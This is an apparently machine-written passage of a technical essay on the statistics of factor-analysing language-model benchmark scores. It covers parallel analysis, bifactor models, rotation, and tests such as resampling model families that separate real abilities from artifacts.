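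Another approach is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep the factors that come before the bend where the curve flattens. The bend is obvious when the eigenvalues are 3.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but real curves are often ambiguous. Burnell and colleagues' plot for their 27 tasks suggested three or four factors.

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, compares each factor's eigenvalue with eigenvalues from random data instead of with a fixed threshold of 1. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the score matrix and calculates their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the average, or the 95th percentile, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Ilić and Gignac cite a simulation study in which the procedure gave the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

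The Hull method weighs the gain in fit against the number of parameters that each new factor adds. With 27 tasks, a third factor adds 25 parameters and a fourth adds 24. If the third factor raises a measure of fit from 0.70 to 0.75 and the fourth raises it only to 0.76, the gain per parameter is 0.002 for the third factor and 0.0004 for the fourth. The method keeps the number of factors after which this gain per parameter drops most sharply, which is three in this example.

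Researchers can also add factors until the model fits well enough. Most measures of fit start from χ², which grows with both the misfit and the number of models, and from the degrees of freedom (df), the number of distinct entries in the correlation matrix minus the number of estimated parameters. One common measure is

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))]

where n is the number of language models and 0 is the best value. The TLI and CFI instead compare the factor model with a model in which all benchmarks are uncorrelated, and values near 1 are best. The cut-offs are conventions. Ilić and Gignac set the limit for RMSEA at 0.08, while Kearns accepts values up to 0.10.

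### How related models mislead parallel analysis

For p unrelated benchmarks and n independent models, the largest eigenvalue of random data is approximately

(1 + √(p/n))²

With the 19 subtasks and 4,395 models in Kearns's study, this is 1.14. If the models are so closely related that the effective sample size is only 100, it is 2.06. A factor with an eigenvalue of 1.5 passes the first threshold and fails the second. It would need about 376 independent models to pass. (The thresholds for later factors are somewhat lower, but they rise in the same way.)

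Standard parallel analysis uses the first threshold because its random tables have 4,395 independent rows. It therefore tends to keep too many factors when the sample contains families of related models.

How much this matters depends on how similar the models within a family are. If the 4,395 models formed 54 families of equal size, a correlation of 0.74 between the scores of models in the same family would give an effective sample size of about 100 for this purpose. A correlation of 0.12 would give about 2,000 and a threshold of only 1.20. Both correlations are rough estimates from Hardy and colleagues' variance shares. A researcher could avoid the problem by generating random data with the same family structure as the real sample.

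Kearns found five factors with parallel analysis of the raw scores, and six after removing the effect of model size. The sixth was only slightly above its random counterpart, so even a modest loss of effective sample size could eliminate it. Kearns kept five factors in every later model, including those fitted to the transformed scores, which had no separate parallel analysis. Three factors accounted for about 92% of the shared variance in the transformed scores, leaving very little for the other two.

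Related language models also affect measures of fit. If the effective sample size is smaller than n, the correlations contain more chance variation than the formulas assume, and a correct factor model can appear to fit badly. The researcher may then add factors to explain noise.

### How a general factor hides smaller ones

Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. Suppose there are six mathematics benchmarks and six reading benchmarks, with correlations of 0.8 within a subject and 0.7 between subjects. The eigenvalues are 9.2, 0.8 and ten of 0.2. In random data, the second of twelve eigenvalues stays above 1 even with a million independent models, so parallel analysis would reject the second factor. But with that many models, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 would be unmistakable, and a single factor could not reproduce it.

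This is because the random tables have no general factor. Their total variance of 12 is spread fairly evenly over twelve components, whereas the general factor in the example accounts for 9.2 and leaves 2.8 for the other eleven.

This limits what one can conclude from the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, in which parallel analysis found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. That factor explains 75% of the variance, which corresponds to a first principal component with an eigenvalue of about 7.75. The other nine eigenvalues then add up to about 2.25, and the second would need to be at least 44% of that to exceed 1. The result therefore rules out a large second factor but not a moderate one.

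The loadings range from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The factor therefore leaves about 41% of the variance in Humanity's Last Exam unexplained. A separate skill could explain some of that, though chance and a floor effect are also plausible. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same construct, which is a reasonable description of most of the variance.

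Some versions of parallel analysis put communalities instead of 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. In the example with twelve benchmarks, this lowers the second eigenvalue to about 0.6 and the random threshold for 600 independent models to roughly 0.3, so the second factor now passes. This version is more sensitive to small factors, including ones too small to be of interest.

### Three dimensions in the WILD data

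Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran each of 65 models from 26 organisations on all 163 tasks with the same software. The resulting dataset, WILD, excludes models built to reason at length before answering. The first component accounted for almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components exceeded the 95th percentile of random data.

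Krumdick and colleagues used three dimensions in their main model, which predicts a language model's scores on new tasks from its answers to a small number of questions. Two dimensions worked well with data from few tasks and questions but poorly with data from more. With plenty of data, more than three dimensions often worked better. They kept three because choosing the number that did best on the test data would have biased their results.

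For prediction, the best number of factors depends on how much data there is to estimate each language model's abilities. The extra dimensions seem to contain useful information. In one comparison, a one-dimensional model did about as well as the three-dimensional one after 16 questions, but after 128 questions the three-dimensional model had a lower error on every task.

The number of benchmarks also limits the number of factors. In common factor analysis, p benchmarks provide enough information to estimate k factors only if (p − k)² is at least p + k. Krakauer's five benchmarks could therefore support at most two factors, whereas the 44 benchmarks of Maimon and colleagues could in theory support up to 35. In practice, a factor usually needs about three benchmarks to be well defined. A skill that only one benchmark tests cannot appear as a common factor, so Krakauer's single factor does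 not necessarily conflict with the eight that Maimon and colleagues found.

### The three factors of Burnell and colleagues

Random data for as many models and tasks as Burnell and colleagues used (29 and 27) would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3.9. The Hull method suggested three factors, and so did a Bayesian analysis that estimates the number of factors along with the loadings. Burnell and colleagues named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factor model had a high RMSEA and a poor CFI (0.70) and TLI (0.61).

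The language modelling factor might partly reflect how the tasks were scored. Three of the four tasks with high loadings on it are scored in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a passage of text:

| Task | Text | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterAAE | tweets in African-American and White-aligned English | 1.00 |
| ICE | English from several countries | 0.90 |
| The Pile | a varied collection of English text | 0.88 |
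| BLiMP | pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.80 |

The first three correlate with one another at 0.91 to 0.96. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because they use different texts but share both the measure and the task of predicting the next piece of text. BLiMP uses a different measure, how often a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, but still correlates with the other three at 0.73 to 0.81. This is evidence that the similarity is not purely an effect of the measure. However, all four tasks use the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text and do not require it to answer a question, so the factor could reflect either skill at modelling language or this way of testing.

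The factor scores show a more serious problem. On the language modelling factor, one small OpenAI model, InstructGPT text-ada-001, scored −4.00, far below every other model. It alone accounts for 56% of the sum of the squared published scores. Its untuned counterpart, GPT-3 ada, scored −0.51. Scores on the factor correlated at −0.50 with instruction tuning, so mixing base and tuned models probably also contributed to the factor.

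The reasoning factor depends even more on a few models. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, scored 3.58 and 3.11. The next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. The two davinci models account for 78% of the sum of the squared scores. They may well have been much better at reasoning, but they are so closely related that any other feature that set them apart from the rest could have produced the same factor.

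The Bayesian analysis gave very similar loadings, which makes it less likely that the factors are an artifact of the estimation method. But it used the same 29 models, so it could not show whether the same factors would appear without the davinci models or text-ada-001.

### From one factor to a bifactor model

Ilić and Gignac began with a theory from human intelligence research. They expected a general factor above four narrower ones: fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. When they fitted this model to their sample of 591 models, two narrower factors had negative residual variances, which are impossible.

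They then explored the data without a fixed structure. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.814 against their target of 0.95. In the example with twelve benchmarks, the average correlation of 0.73 implies a first eigenvalue of at least 9.03. That leaves less than 3 for the other eleven eigenvalues combined, so parallel analysis could easily have missed a real second factor.

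Extracting two factors raised the TLI only to 0.870. The factors correlated at 0.78, and HellaSwag loaded at 1.07 on one of them, which Ilić and Gignac took as a sign that the solution was unstable.

They next tried a bifactor model with a general factor for all twelve tests and a second factor for knowledge and reading. They also let the residuals, or error terms, of HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate, and did the same for European history and US history. After fitting this model, they added a correlation between the residuals of two mathematics tests, which they chose using a statistic that shows which additional parameter would improve the fit. The final model had a TLI of 0.977 and a CFI of 0.984.

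The factor model's RMSEA was 0.089, above the paper's limit of 0.08. The paper accepted the model because another fit measure was very good and because simulations have shown that RMSEA can be too sensitive to residual correlations that a model leaves out. The RMSEA value also depends on treating the 591 language models as independent. The χ² was 250 with 44 degrees of freedom. If the sample were worth only 100 independent language models, the same misfit would give a χ² of about 42, which would be no reason to reject the factor model.

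A residual correlation has the same effect as a small factor shared by only two tests, so the final model is more complicated than "one general factor and one group factor" suggests. It has 34 parameters, ten more than a one-factor model.

Each of the three pairs shares something besides ability. Both history tests require reading long passages. The two mathematics tests draw questions from the same elementary mathematics test. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are the only multiple-choice tests in the study that do not come from MMLU, so their question format could explain some of their similarity. The additions are sensible, but Ilić and Gignac chose them after looking at the data and then measured the fit on the same data. Their two larger samples are not an independent check, because all three samples come from the same set of 2,415 models.

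The general factor does not depend much on these details. Its loadings averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, while loadings on the knowledge and reading factor averaged 0.50. The evidence for this second factor is weaker because the factor emerged only after the planned model and two simpler ones had failed.

### Why bifactor models fit so easily

Because every question has both a general and a specific loading, a bifactor model includes three simpler models as special cases. It becomes a one-factor model if all the specific loadings are zero, and a set of unrelated factors if all the general loadings are zero. A second-order model, in which a general factor influences the benchmark factors and these influence the answers, is a bifactor model in which the ratio of the general loading to the specific loading is the same for every question within a benchmark. The bifactor model can therefore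 always fit at least as well as these three, even if one of them is correct.

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each structure to many random selections of questions and tested how well it predicted held-out answers. The parameter counts in the table include only loadings and correlations between factors, for an illustrative selection of ten questions from each benchmark. AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

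| Structure | Parameters | RMSEA | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 60 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 60 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Second-order | 66 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 75 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 120 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 135 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

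The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA but was among the worst at prediction. Hardy and colleagues used the held-out answers to detect overfitting, in which a statistical model fits chance patterns in its data. Overfitting may not fully explain the low AUC of the two structures with freely correlated factors. Fifteen extra correlations are few for a sample of more than 4,000 language models, so difficulty in estimating the factor scores is also a plausible cause.

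The model with six unrelated factors predicted answers almost as well as the bifactor model, although it has no general factor. A language model's score on the MATH factor already reflects any general ability that helps it with MATH, so predicting another MATH answer does not require a separate general factor. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks. Unrelated factors cannot reproduce those correlations, which is why the model that used them had the worst RMSEA of the six factor models.

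In another check, Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, keeping the number of questions per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, although mixing up the questions should have made the fit much worse if the specific factors represented skills particular to each benchmark. Much of the flexible structures' good fit must therefore come from the general factor and their flexibility, and only part from the real grouping of the questions.

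Hardy and colleagues call the bifactor model "imperfect and prone to overfit", but they prefer it because it does well on both fit and prediction and is easy to interpret. Their results give good support for a general factor on this leaderboard, but less support for treating the six specific factors as distinct skills. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

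### Rotating the axes

Rotation can still change the loadings after the number of factors is fixed. Suppose several mathematics benchmarks each load 0.8 on the first factor and 0.3 on the second, while several reading benchmarks each load 0.8 and −0.3. The first factor is then a general factor, and the second contrasts mathematics with reading.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces each pair of loadings (a, b) with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The mathematics benchmarks now load 0.78 and 0.35, and the reading benchmarks load 0.35 and 0.78. The general factor has disappeared, and the benchmarks seem to measure two separate skills.

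The rotation does not change the fit. Before it, the predicted correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.73 between two mathematics benchmarks and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55 between a mathematics and a reading benchmark. After it, the predicted correlations are 0.78² + 0.35² = 0.73 and 2 × 0.78 × 0.35 = 0.55. In matrix form, the rotation replaces the loadings L with LT, where TTᵀ is the identity matrix, so (LT)(LT)ᵀ = LTTᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ. Every angle therefore predicts the same correlations, and no amount of data can show which angle is right.

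This is an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation allows them to correlate. In the example, it can give each subject a factor of its own, with no loadings on the other, if the two factors correlate at 0.75. A bifactor model with three uncorrelated factors also predicts the same correlations:

| Description | Mathematics loadings | Reading loadings | Correlation between factors |
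|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and contrast | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80, −0.30 | 0 |
| Two skills, orthogonal | 0.78, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.78 | 0 |
| Two skills, oblique | 0.85, 0 | 0, 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Bifactor | 0.74, 0.42, 0 | 0.74, 0, 0.42 | 0 |

In the oblique solution, the general factor shows up in the correlation between the two skills rather than in the loadings. A researcher who reports oblique factors without their correlations therefore leaves out the evidence for a general ability.

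Software chooses the rotation angle by a rule. The most common orthogonal rule, varimax, makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible, so that each factor has a few high loadings and many low ones. A general factor with equal loadings on every benchmark gets zero, the lowest possible score on this criterion. Varimax therefore tends to split up a general factor, whereas unrotated PCA produces one whenever all the correlations are positive.

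Burnell and colleagues used oblimin, an oblique rotation, and found that varimax gave very similar results. Their comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22 with each other. They conclude that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". But the average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component of the same data would account for at least 58% of the variance. Someone who stopped there could have reported a strong general factor. The disagreement between this study and those that found one factor is therefore partly a difference in description.

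Oblique rotation can also produce loadings greater than 1 without anything being wrong, because when factors correlate, a loading is a regression weight and not a correlation. In Ilić and Gignac's two-factor solution, the factors correlated at 0.78. If HellaSwag's loading of 1.07 on one factor came with a loading of −0.15 on the other, the two factors would explain 1.07² + 0.15² − 2 × 1.07 × 0.15 × 0.78 = 0.92 of its variance, which is possible. The loading of 1.07 alone was therefore weak evidence that the solution was unstable, although the low TLI was still a good reason to reject it.

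### What a factor's name adds

Software numbers the factors, and researchers name them by looking for what the benchmarks with high loadings have in common. Burnell and colleagues call this step "inherently somewhat subjective". To help, their first author labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require.

Researchers label the same benchmark differently. Burnell and colleagues list HellaSwag under domain knowledge in their table, call it a commonsense reasoning task in their text, and found that it loaded on the factor they named comprehension. Ilić and Gignac classified it as a test of fluid reasoning. A factor on which HellaSwag loads highly could therefore have at least four names.

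Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor shows how much a name can leave out. GSM8K and MATH loaded 0.96 and 0.86, which fits the name. However, the two highest loadings belonged to TruthfulQA (1.03) and the social bias test BBQ (1.01), and a task on recognising toxic comments loaded 0.83. Questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, loaded only 0.46, and the Bayesian analysis did not assign them to any factor. Two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning, bAbI and Dyck, loaded 0.40 and 0.28.

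Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA and BBQ require a model to reason about the question rather than rely on stored associations, and that the factor mainly represents complex inductive reasoning. Ai2's BenchMIRT provides some independent support for BBQ, which it also placed with general reasoning. But Burnell and colleagues proposed their interpretation after seeing the loadings, which would also fit a factor that only separates the two davinci models from the rest.

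Researchers also disagree about what to call a general factor. Ilić and Gignac chose "artificial general ability" over "artificial general intelligence" because their tests might measure what models have learned rather than how well they handle new problems. Haznitrama and colleagues call theirs "general capability", while Kearns regards the dominant factor in BBH as a proxy for model size. All three names fit high positive loadings on nearly every test, so choosing among them requires evidence from outside the factor analysis.

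## Tests that tell an artifact from a stable factor

A stable factor reappears when a researcher changes something that should not matter, such as which members of a model family are in the sample. Each test changes only part of the analysis, so it can expose only artifacts from that part.

### Repeating an analysis on the same models

Rerunning a factor program on the same score matrix, as Ai2 did with BenchMIRT, tests the fitting procedure but doesn't show how much the result would vary with another sample of models. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions, but their test has the same limit because it didn't change the models.

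*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its factor depended on which models were included. It scored 83 language models on 67 creativity datasets and averaged the scores into six domains, such as humour and storytelling. A single factor had an eigenvalue of 4.89 and explained 81.5% of the variance. The study then extracted the factor again from each of 500 random subsets of 60 models. The eigenvalue was about 4.92, with a 95% interval of 4.74 to 5.05, so the factor does not depend on a few unusual models.

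However, drawing models individually leaves the family structure in place. Each draw keeps about 72% of every family, so a family's share of the sample hardly changes. A family of ten would drop out in about one draw in two million. If related models enlarged the factor in the full sample, they would also have enlarged it in nearly all 500 draws.

The interval is probably too narrow even if the models are unrelated, because samples of 60 from the same 83 overlap heavily. If Beaty and colleagues drew without replacement, the spread of an average across draws is only about 62% of its true sampling error.

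### Sampling families instead of models

One remedy is to pick one model at random from each family, refit the factor model and repeat with new picks. Every family then counts equally, however many descendants people have uploaded. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise. The broadest grouping by Hardy and colleagues would leave only 54 models, and a correlation of 0.7 would then have a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.82.

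Resampling whole families uses all the data. The researcher draws families at random with replacement, includes every member of each family drawn, and refits the factor model. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates of each eigenvalue or loading form a confidence interval. In the earlier example of 600 models in 30 closely related families, resampling single models gives a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations for the average score, while resampling families gives about 0.17.

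This wider interval reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but it still centres on the original estimate. If one huge family has biased the correlations, resampling families will not remove that bias, but keeping one model per family will remove most of it.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 tuned models from 31 families and resampled the families. One test concerned BBQ, the social bias benchmark that loaded on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor. BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Its link with reasoning therefore holds in a newer sample and is unlikely to come from one family.

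Desai and colleagues applied this method to correlations but did not fit a factor model to the whole table. No factor analysis of a leaderboard appears to have resampled whole families. Hardy and colleagues came closest by accounting for contributors in part of their analysis.

Both methods require a list of families, and ancestry records are often missing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a screen that does not need these records. No two of its 114 models have right and wrong answers that correlate at 0.8 or more. But this rule has the same weaknesses as Ilić and Gignac's clustering by score.

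Models can also be grouped by fingerprints of their output or vocabulary, though these do not separate shared weights from shared data. In *TokenPrint* (2026), the average similarity was 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their base models, 0.35 between models trained on identical data, and 0.17 between unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared its own measure with Yax and colleagues' PhyloLM on 30 models, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. A researcher should therefore repeat the factor analysis with more than one grouping.

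### Leaving one family out

A factor may exist only because one developer's models have an unusual profile. To check, the researcher refits the factor model several times, leaving out a different model family each time. If a factor disappears without the Claude models, for example, it describes a difference between Anthropic and other developers.

This test can miss an artifact that two families share. In the earlier example, clones that were strong at mathematics and weak at reading made up a fifth of the sample and raised the second eigenvalue from 0.3 to 1.45. If they came from two equally large families with the same profile, removing one family would lower the eigenvalue only to 1.04, and the factor might still seem real. Removing both would return the eigenvalue to 0.3. Leaving out whole developers and groups of similar families is therefore also worthwhile.

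### Comparing two sets of loadings

Each refit produces new loadings to compare with the original ones. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a benchmark's loading is a in one solution and b in the other, the coefficient is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where each sum runs over all the benchmarks. It equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. Researchers commonly treat 0.95 or more as a sign that two factors are the same.

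This threshold is far too easy to reach when all the loadings are positive. Take loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one sample and the reverse order in another. The sum of the products is 2.20, and each sum of squares is 2.30, so φ = 2.20/2.30 = 0.96. The benchmark most closely related to the factor in one sample is the least closely related in the other, yet the coefficient suggests the same factor. (The ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings is −1.)

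A random baseline makes the coefficient easier to interpret. To compute one, the researcher shuffles the benchmark labels in one solution many times and recalculates φ each time. For the four loadings above, the average φ over all possible orders is 0.978, so an observed value of 0.97 would be below the average for a random match.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a permutation baseline to test language models as simulated survey respondents. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, had them answer workplace questionnaires, and compared the factor loadings with those from 263 employees' answers. For each model and questionnaire, they built the baseline by shuffling the question labels 500 times.

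| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average after shuffling | Models that beat the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 with a usable solution |

On work engagement, 10 of the 37 models fell within the range of the random baseline, including one with a coefficient of 0.856. The average coefficient was lower on work performance, but the evidence of a match was much stronger because shuffled loadings rarely agreed.

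Leaderboards are more like the engagement questionnaire, since their general factors usually have high loadings on every benchmark. A φ of 0.98 between two samples is therefore weak evidence that the factor means the same thing in both. The correlation between the two sets of loadings is more informative, but it is unstable when the loadings within each set are nearly equal, because their order then depends on small chance differences.

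### Equal and free loadings for base and tuned models

To check whether a factor comes from mixing base and tuned models, the researcher fits one factor model to both groups at once. Each group has its own average on every benchmark, so a gap between the groups' averages cannot create a factor. The researcher first holds the loadings equal across the groups, then refits the model with the loadings free to differ. With six benchmarks and one factor, the second fit has five more parameters. If the loadings are really equal, χ² will fall by more than 11.1 in only about 5% of samples. A larger fall suggests that the factor's relation to some benchmarks differs between the groups.

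The comparison must use covariances rather than correlations. Suppose every benchmark has an unstandardised loading of 1 and an error variance of 1 among both base and tuned models. If the factor's variance is 1 among base models and 4 among tuned models, the standardised loadings are √(1/2) = 0.71 and √(4/5) = 0.89. Someone who analysed each group's correlations separately would conclude that the factor differed between the groups, although only its variance did.

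Equal loadings do not rule out artifacts that affect both groups in the same way, such as a wide range of model sizes. The χ² threshold also assumes that the models are independent, so including related models from the same family can make equal loadings seem to fit badly. The test also needs large samples. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried a similar comparison between simulated and human respondents, but omitted it because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales.

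### Refitting within bands of size and date

If differences in size or release date create a factor, it should weaken among models of similar size and age. To test this, researchers can divide the sample into bands, such as 1 to 4 billion, 4 to 15 billion and over 15 billion parameters, and refit the factor model in each. Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, and report that their findings held in both periods.

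Correlations will usually be lower within a band of models even if the ability is real, because the models are closer together. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* with more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models. Benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on the same number of models drawn at random, and the gap grew as the number of models shrank. Kendall's τ between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and the conversation test MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models included.

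A smaller eigenvalue within a band is therefore not enough to show that a factor is an artifact. A better check is to compare covariances, as in the test for base and tuned models, and see whether the benchmarks still share variance within each band.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and reporting results separately for wide and narrow ranges of ability. Ten models may be enough for a rough comparison of rankings, but not for a factor analysis. A correlation of 0.7 among ten independent models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.92. The interval would include zero with five models, which is the minimum that both Perlitz and colleagues and Epoch AI required for a pair of benchmarks.

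The bands should not depend on the benchmark scores. Suppose every model in a band has the same total score on six benchmarks with equal variances and equal correlations r. The variance of the total is proportional to 6 + 30r and must be zero because the total is constant, so r = −0.2. The correlations within the band would be negative regardless of which abilities the benchmarks measure.

### One stable pair on an unstable leaderboard

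*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied a form of this test to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all 4,576 models, BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96. In seven subpopulations, the correlation ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 among Qwen models. The two benchmarks therefore rank models in nearly the same order, and this agreement does not depend on one family or a wide range of sizes.

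But six benchmarks form 15 pairs, and a factor solution depends on all of them. BBH and MMLU-Pro could correlate at 0.96 because both load highly on a general factor or because they share a narrower one. Sha and Zhao also calculated an overall measure, effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 if one component has all the variance and 6 if six components have equal shares. It was 1.7 for the full leaderboard and between 1.49 and 2.20 in the subpopulations. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other five components, the first component's share in the subpopulations ranges from about two thirds to four fifths.

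Another pair, MATH and MuSR, correlated at about 0.5 across the full leaderboard but at −0.64 in a selected subset of 188 models with public subtask scores. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes. However, after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and 0.32 among the models on the full leaderboard with known sizes. They acknowledge that selection or training style probably also contributed. The mix of base and tuned models is one plausible cause, because Hardy and colleagues estimated that tuning was related in opposite directions to the MATH and MuSR factors.

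Sha and Zhao also tested whether components reappear in different models. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,140 tasks, eight components passed parallel analysis by exceeding the 95th percentile of shuffled data. They then split the 153 models into random halves 50 times. The first component agreed well between the halves, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second agreed moderately, at 0.69. The others were below 0.5. A component can pass parallel analysis and still depend on which models are in the sample. Even 0.86 may be an overestimate, because a random split can put models from the same family in both halves. Splitting by family would avoid this.

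### Simulating one ability with the real floors and ceilings

Parallel analysis compares a score matrix with random data that contain no ability at all. To find out whether a second factor only reflects test difficulty, a researcher needs simulated data with one ability and the same floors and ceilings as the real benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the score to a single ability, with the right guessing level and ceiling.
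2. Give each simulated model an ability, with similar values for members of the same family.
3. Generate scores from the curves, with the chance error expected for the real number of questions.
4. Run the original factor analysis on the simulated scores.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times and compare the real eigenvalues with the simulated ones.

In the earlier example of two easy and two hard tests, a single ability produced a second eigenvalue of 1.1. The simulated values would also be close to 1.1, so a second eigenvalue of that size in real data would not be evidence of a second ability.

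The simulation can also detect a factor that parallel analysis misses. In the example of six mathematics and six reading benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 0.8, below the random threshold of about 1. With one ability and the same average correlation, every eigenvalue after the first would be about 0.25, apart from chance variation, so 0.8 would stand out clearly.

A second factor that passes this test could still come from contamination or from mixing base and tuned models, since the simulation includes neither. The result also depends on the shape of the curves, because the wrong shape gives the simulated scores too little or too much curvature.

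Sha and Zhao used a simpler check for ceiling effects on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. As the average success rate of 134 coding agents rose from 25% to 66%, effective dimensionality fell by 28%. The downward trend disappeared when they kept only the 70 of 500 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%. The fall therefore seems to be at least partly due to saturation, rather than to agents' abilities becoming more alike.

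Sha and Zhao were less successful in ruling out floor effects on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones. They consider the fall genuine because it remained after they gave every benchmark the same variance within each group. But rescaling scores does not change their correlations, which would be low among weak models if many of them were guessing. They also grouped the models by total score, which itself changes the correlations. Simulating scores from a single ability and grouping them the same way would show how much of the fall these two effects explain.

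### Predicting benchmarks left out of the fit

A real ability should help predict performance on benchmarks that the researcher did not use to find it. To test this, the researcher removes one benchmark, estimates each model's factor scores from the others, and fits the relation between these scores and the removed benchmark using only some model families. The researcher then checks how well this relation predicts the remaining families' scores on the removed benchmark. Holding out whole families matters because scores from models in the same family can make the prediction look too good.

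Predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis is a useful way to choose the number of factors. If a second factor comes from questions that leaked from two benchmarks, it should not improve predictions for a third. However, a factor that reflects a real skill tested only by those two benchmarks would not improve them either. New questions of the same kind can separate the two explanations, because the skill should carry over to them and memorised answers should not.

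A factor that reflects only model size would predict nearly any benchmark, so good predictions do not prove that the factor is an ability. The comparison should include a prediction from size alone, as Kearns's did. The missing benchmark should also use a different scoring method, because Desai and colleagues found that having a language model as the judge for both benchmarks predicted their correlation better than a shared concept did. When Beaty and colleagues refitted their creativity factor separately by scoring method, it accounted for 73.6% of the variance with formula-based scores and 85.5% with scores from language-model judges, so it does not depend on the judges.

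Desai and colleagues also used a weaker prediction test, which holds out single answers instead of whole benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one shared ability and then two separate abilities to 80% of the answers, and predicted the rest. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, less than the 0.016 when both tested reasoning. This is good evidence that the reasoning and knowledge labels do not mark distinct abilities in these language models.

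The improvement was largest, at 0.062, between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of not refusing harmless ones. But language models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and the one-ability model can't represent opposite rankings. A single tendency to refuse could therefore explain the result, unless Desai and colleagues reversed one set of scores, as they did for some other benchmarks. They calculated the intervals for these figures by resampling questions, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with other language models.

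### Which test exposes which artifact

| Artifact | Test | Result that points to an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates and large families | Keep one model per family; resample whole families | The factor shrinks, or its loadings vary widely |
| One unusual developer | Leave one family or developer out | The factor disappears with those models |
| Spread in size and date | Refit within bands | Benchmarks share little variance within a band |
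| Mixing base and tuned models | Fit equal, then free loadings with separate averages | The factor appears only in the pooled sample |
| Ceilings, floors and guessing | Simulate one ability | Simulated second eigenvalues match the real one |
| Contamination | Predict scores on new questions of the same kind | The factor predicts old questions but not new ones |
| PCA instead of factor analysis | Fit a common factor model | The component consists mostly of one benchmark |
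| Too many factors | Predict benchmarks and families left out of the fit | The extra factor does not reduce the error |
| Rotation | Compare the correlations each solution predicts | Different loadings predict the same correlations |
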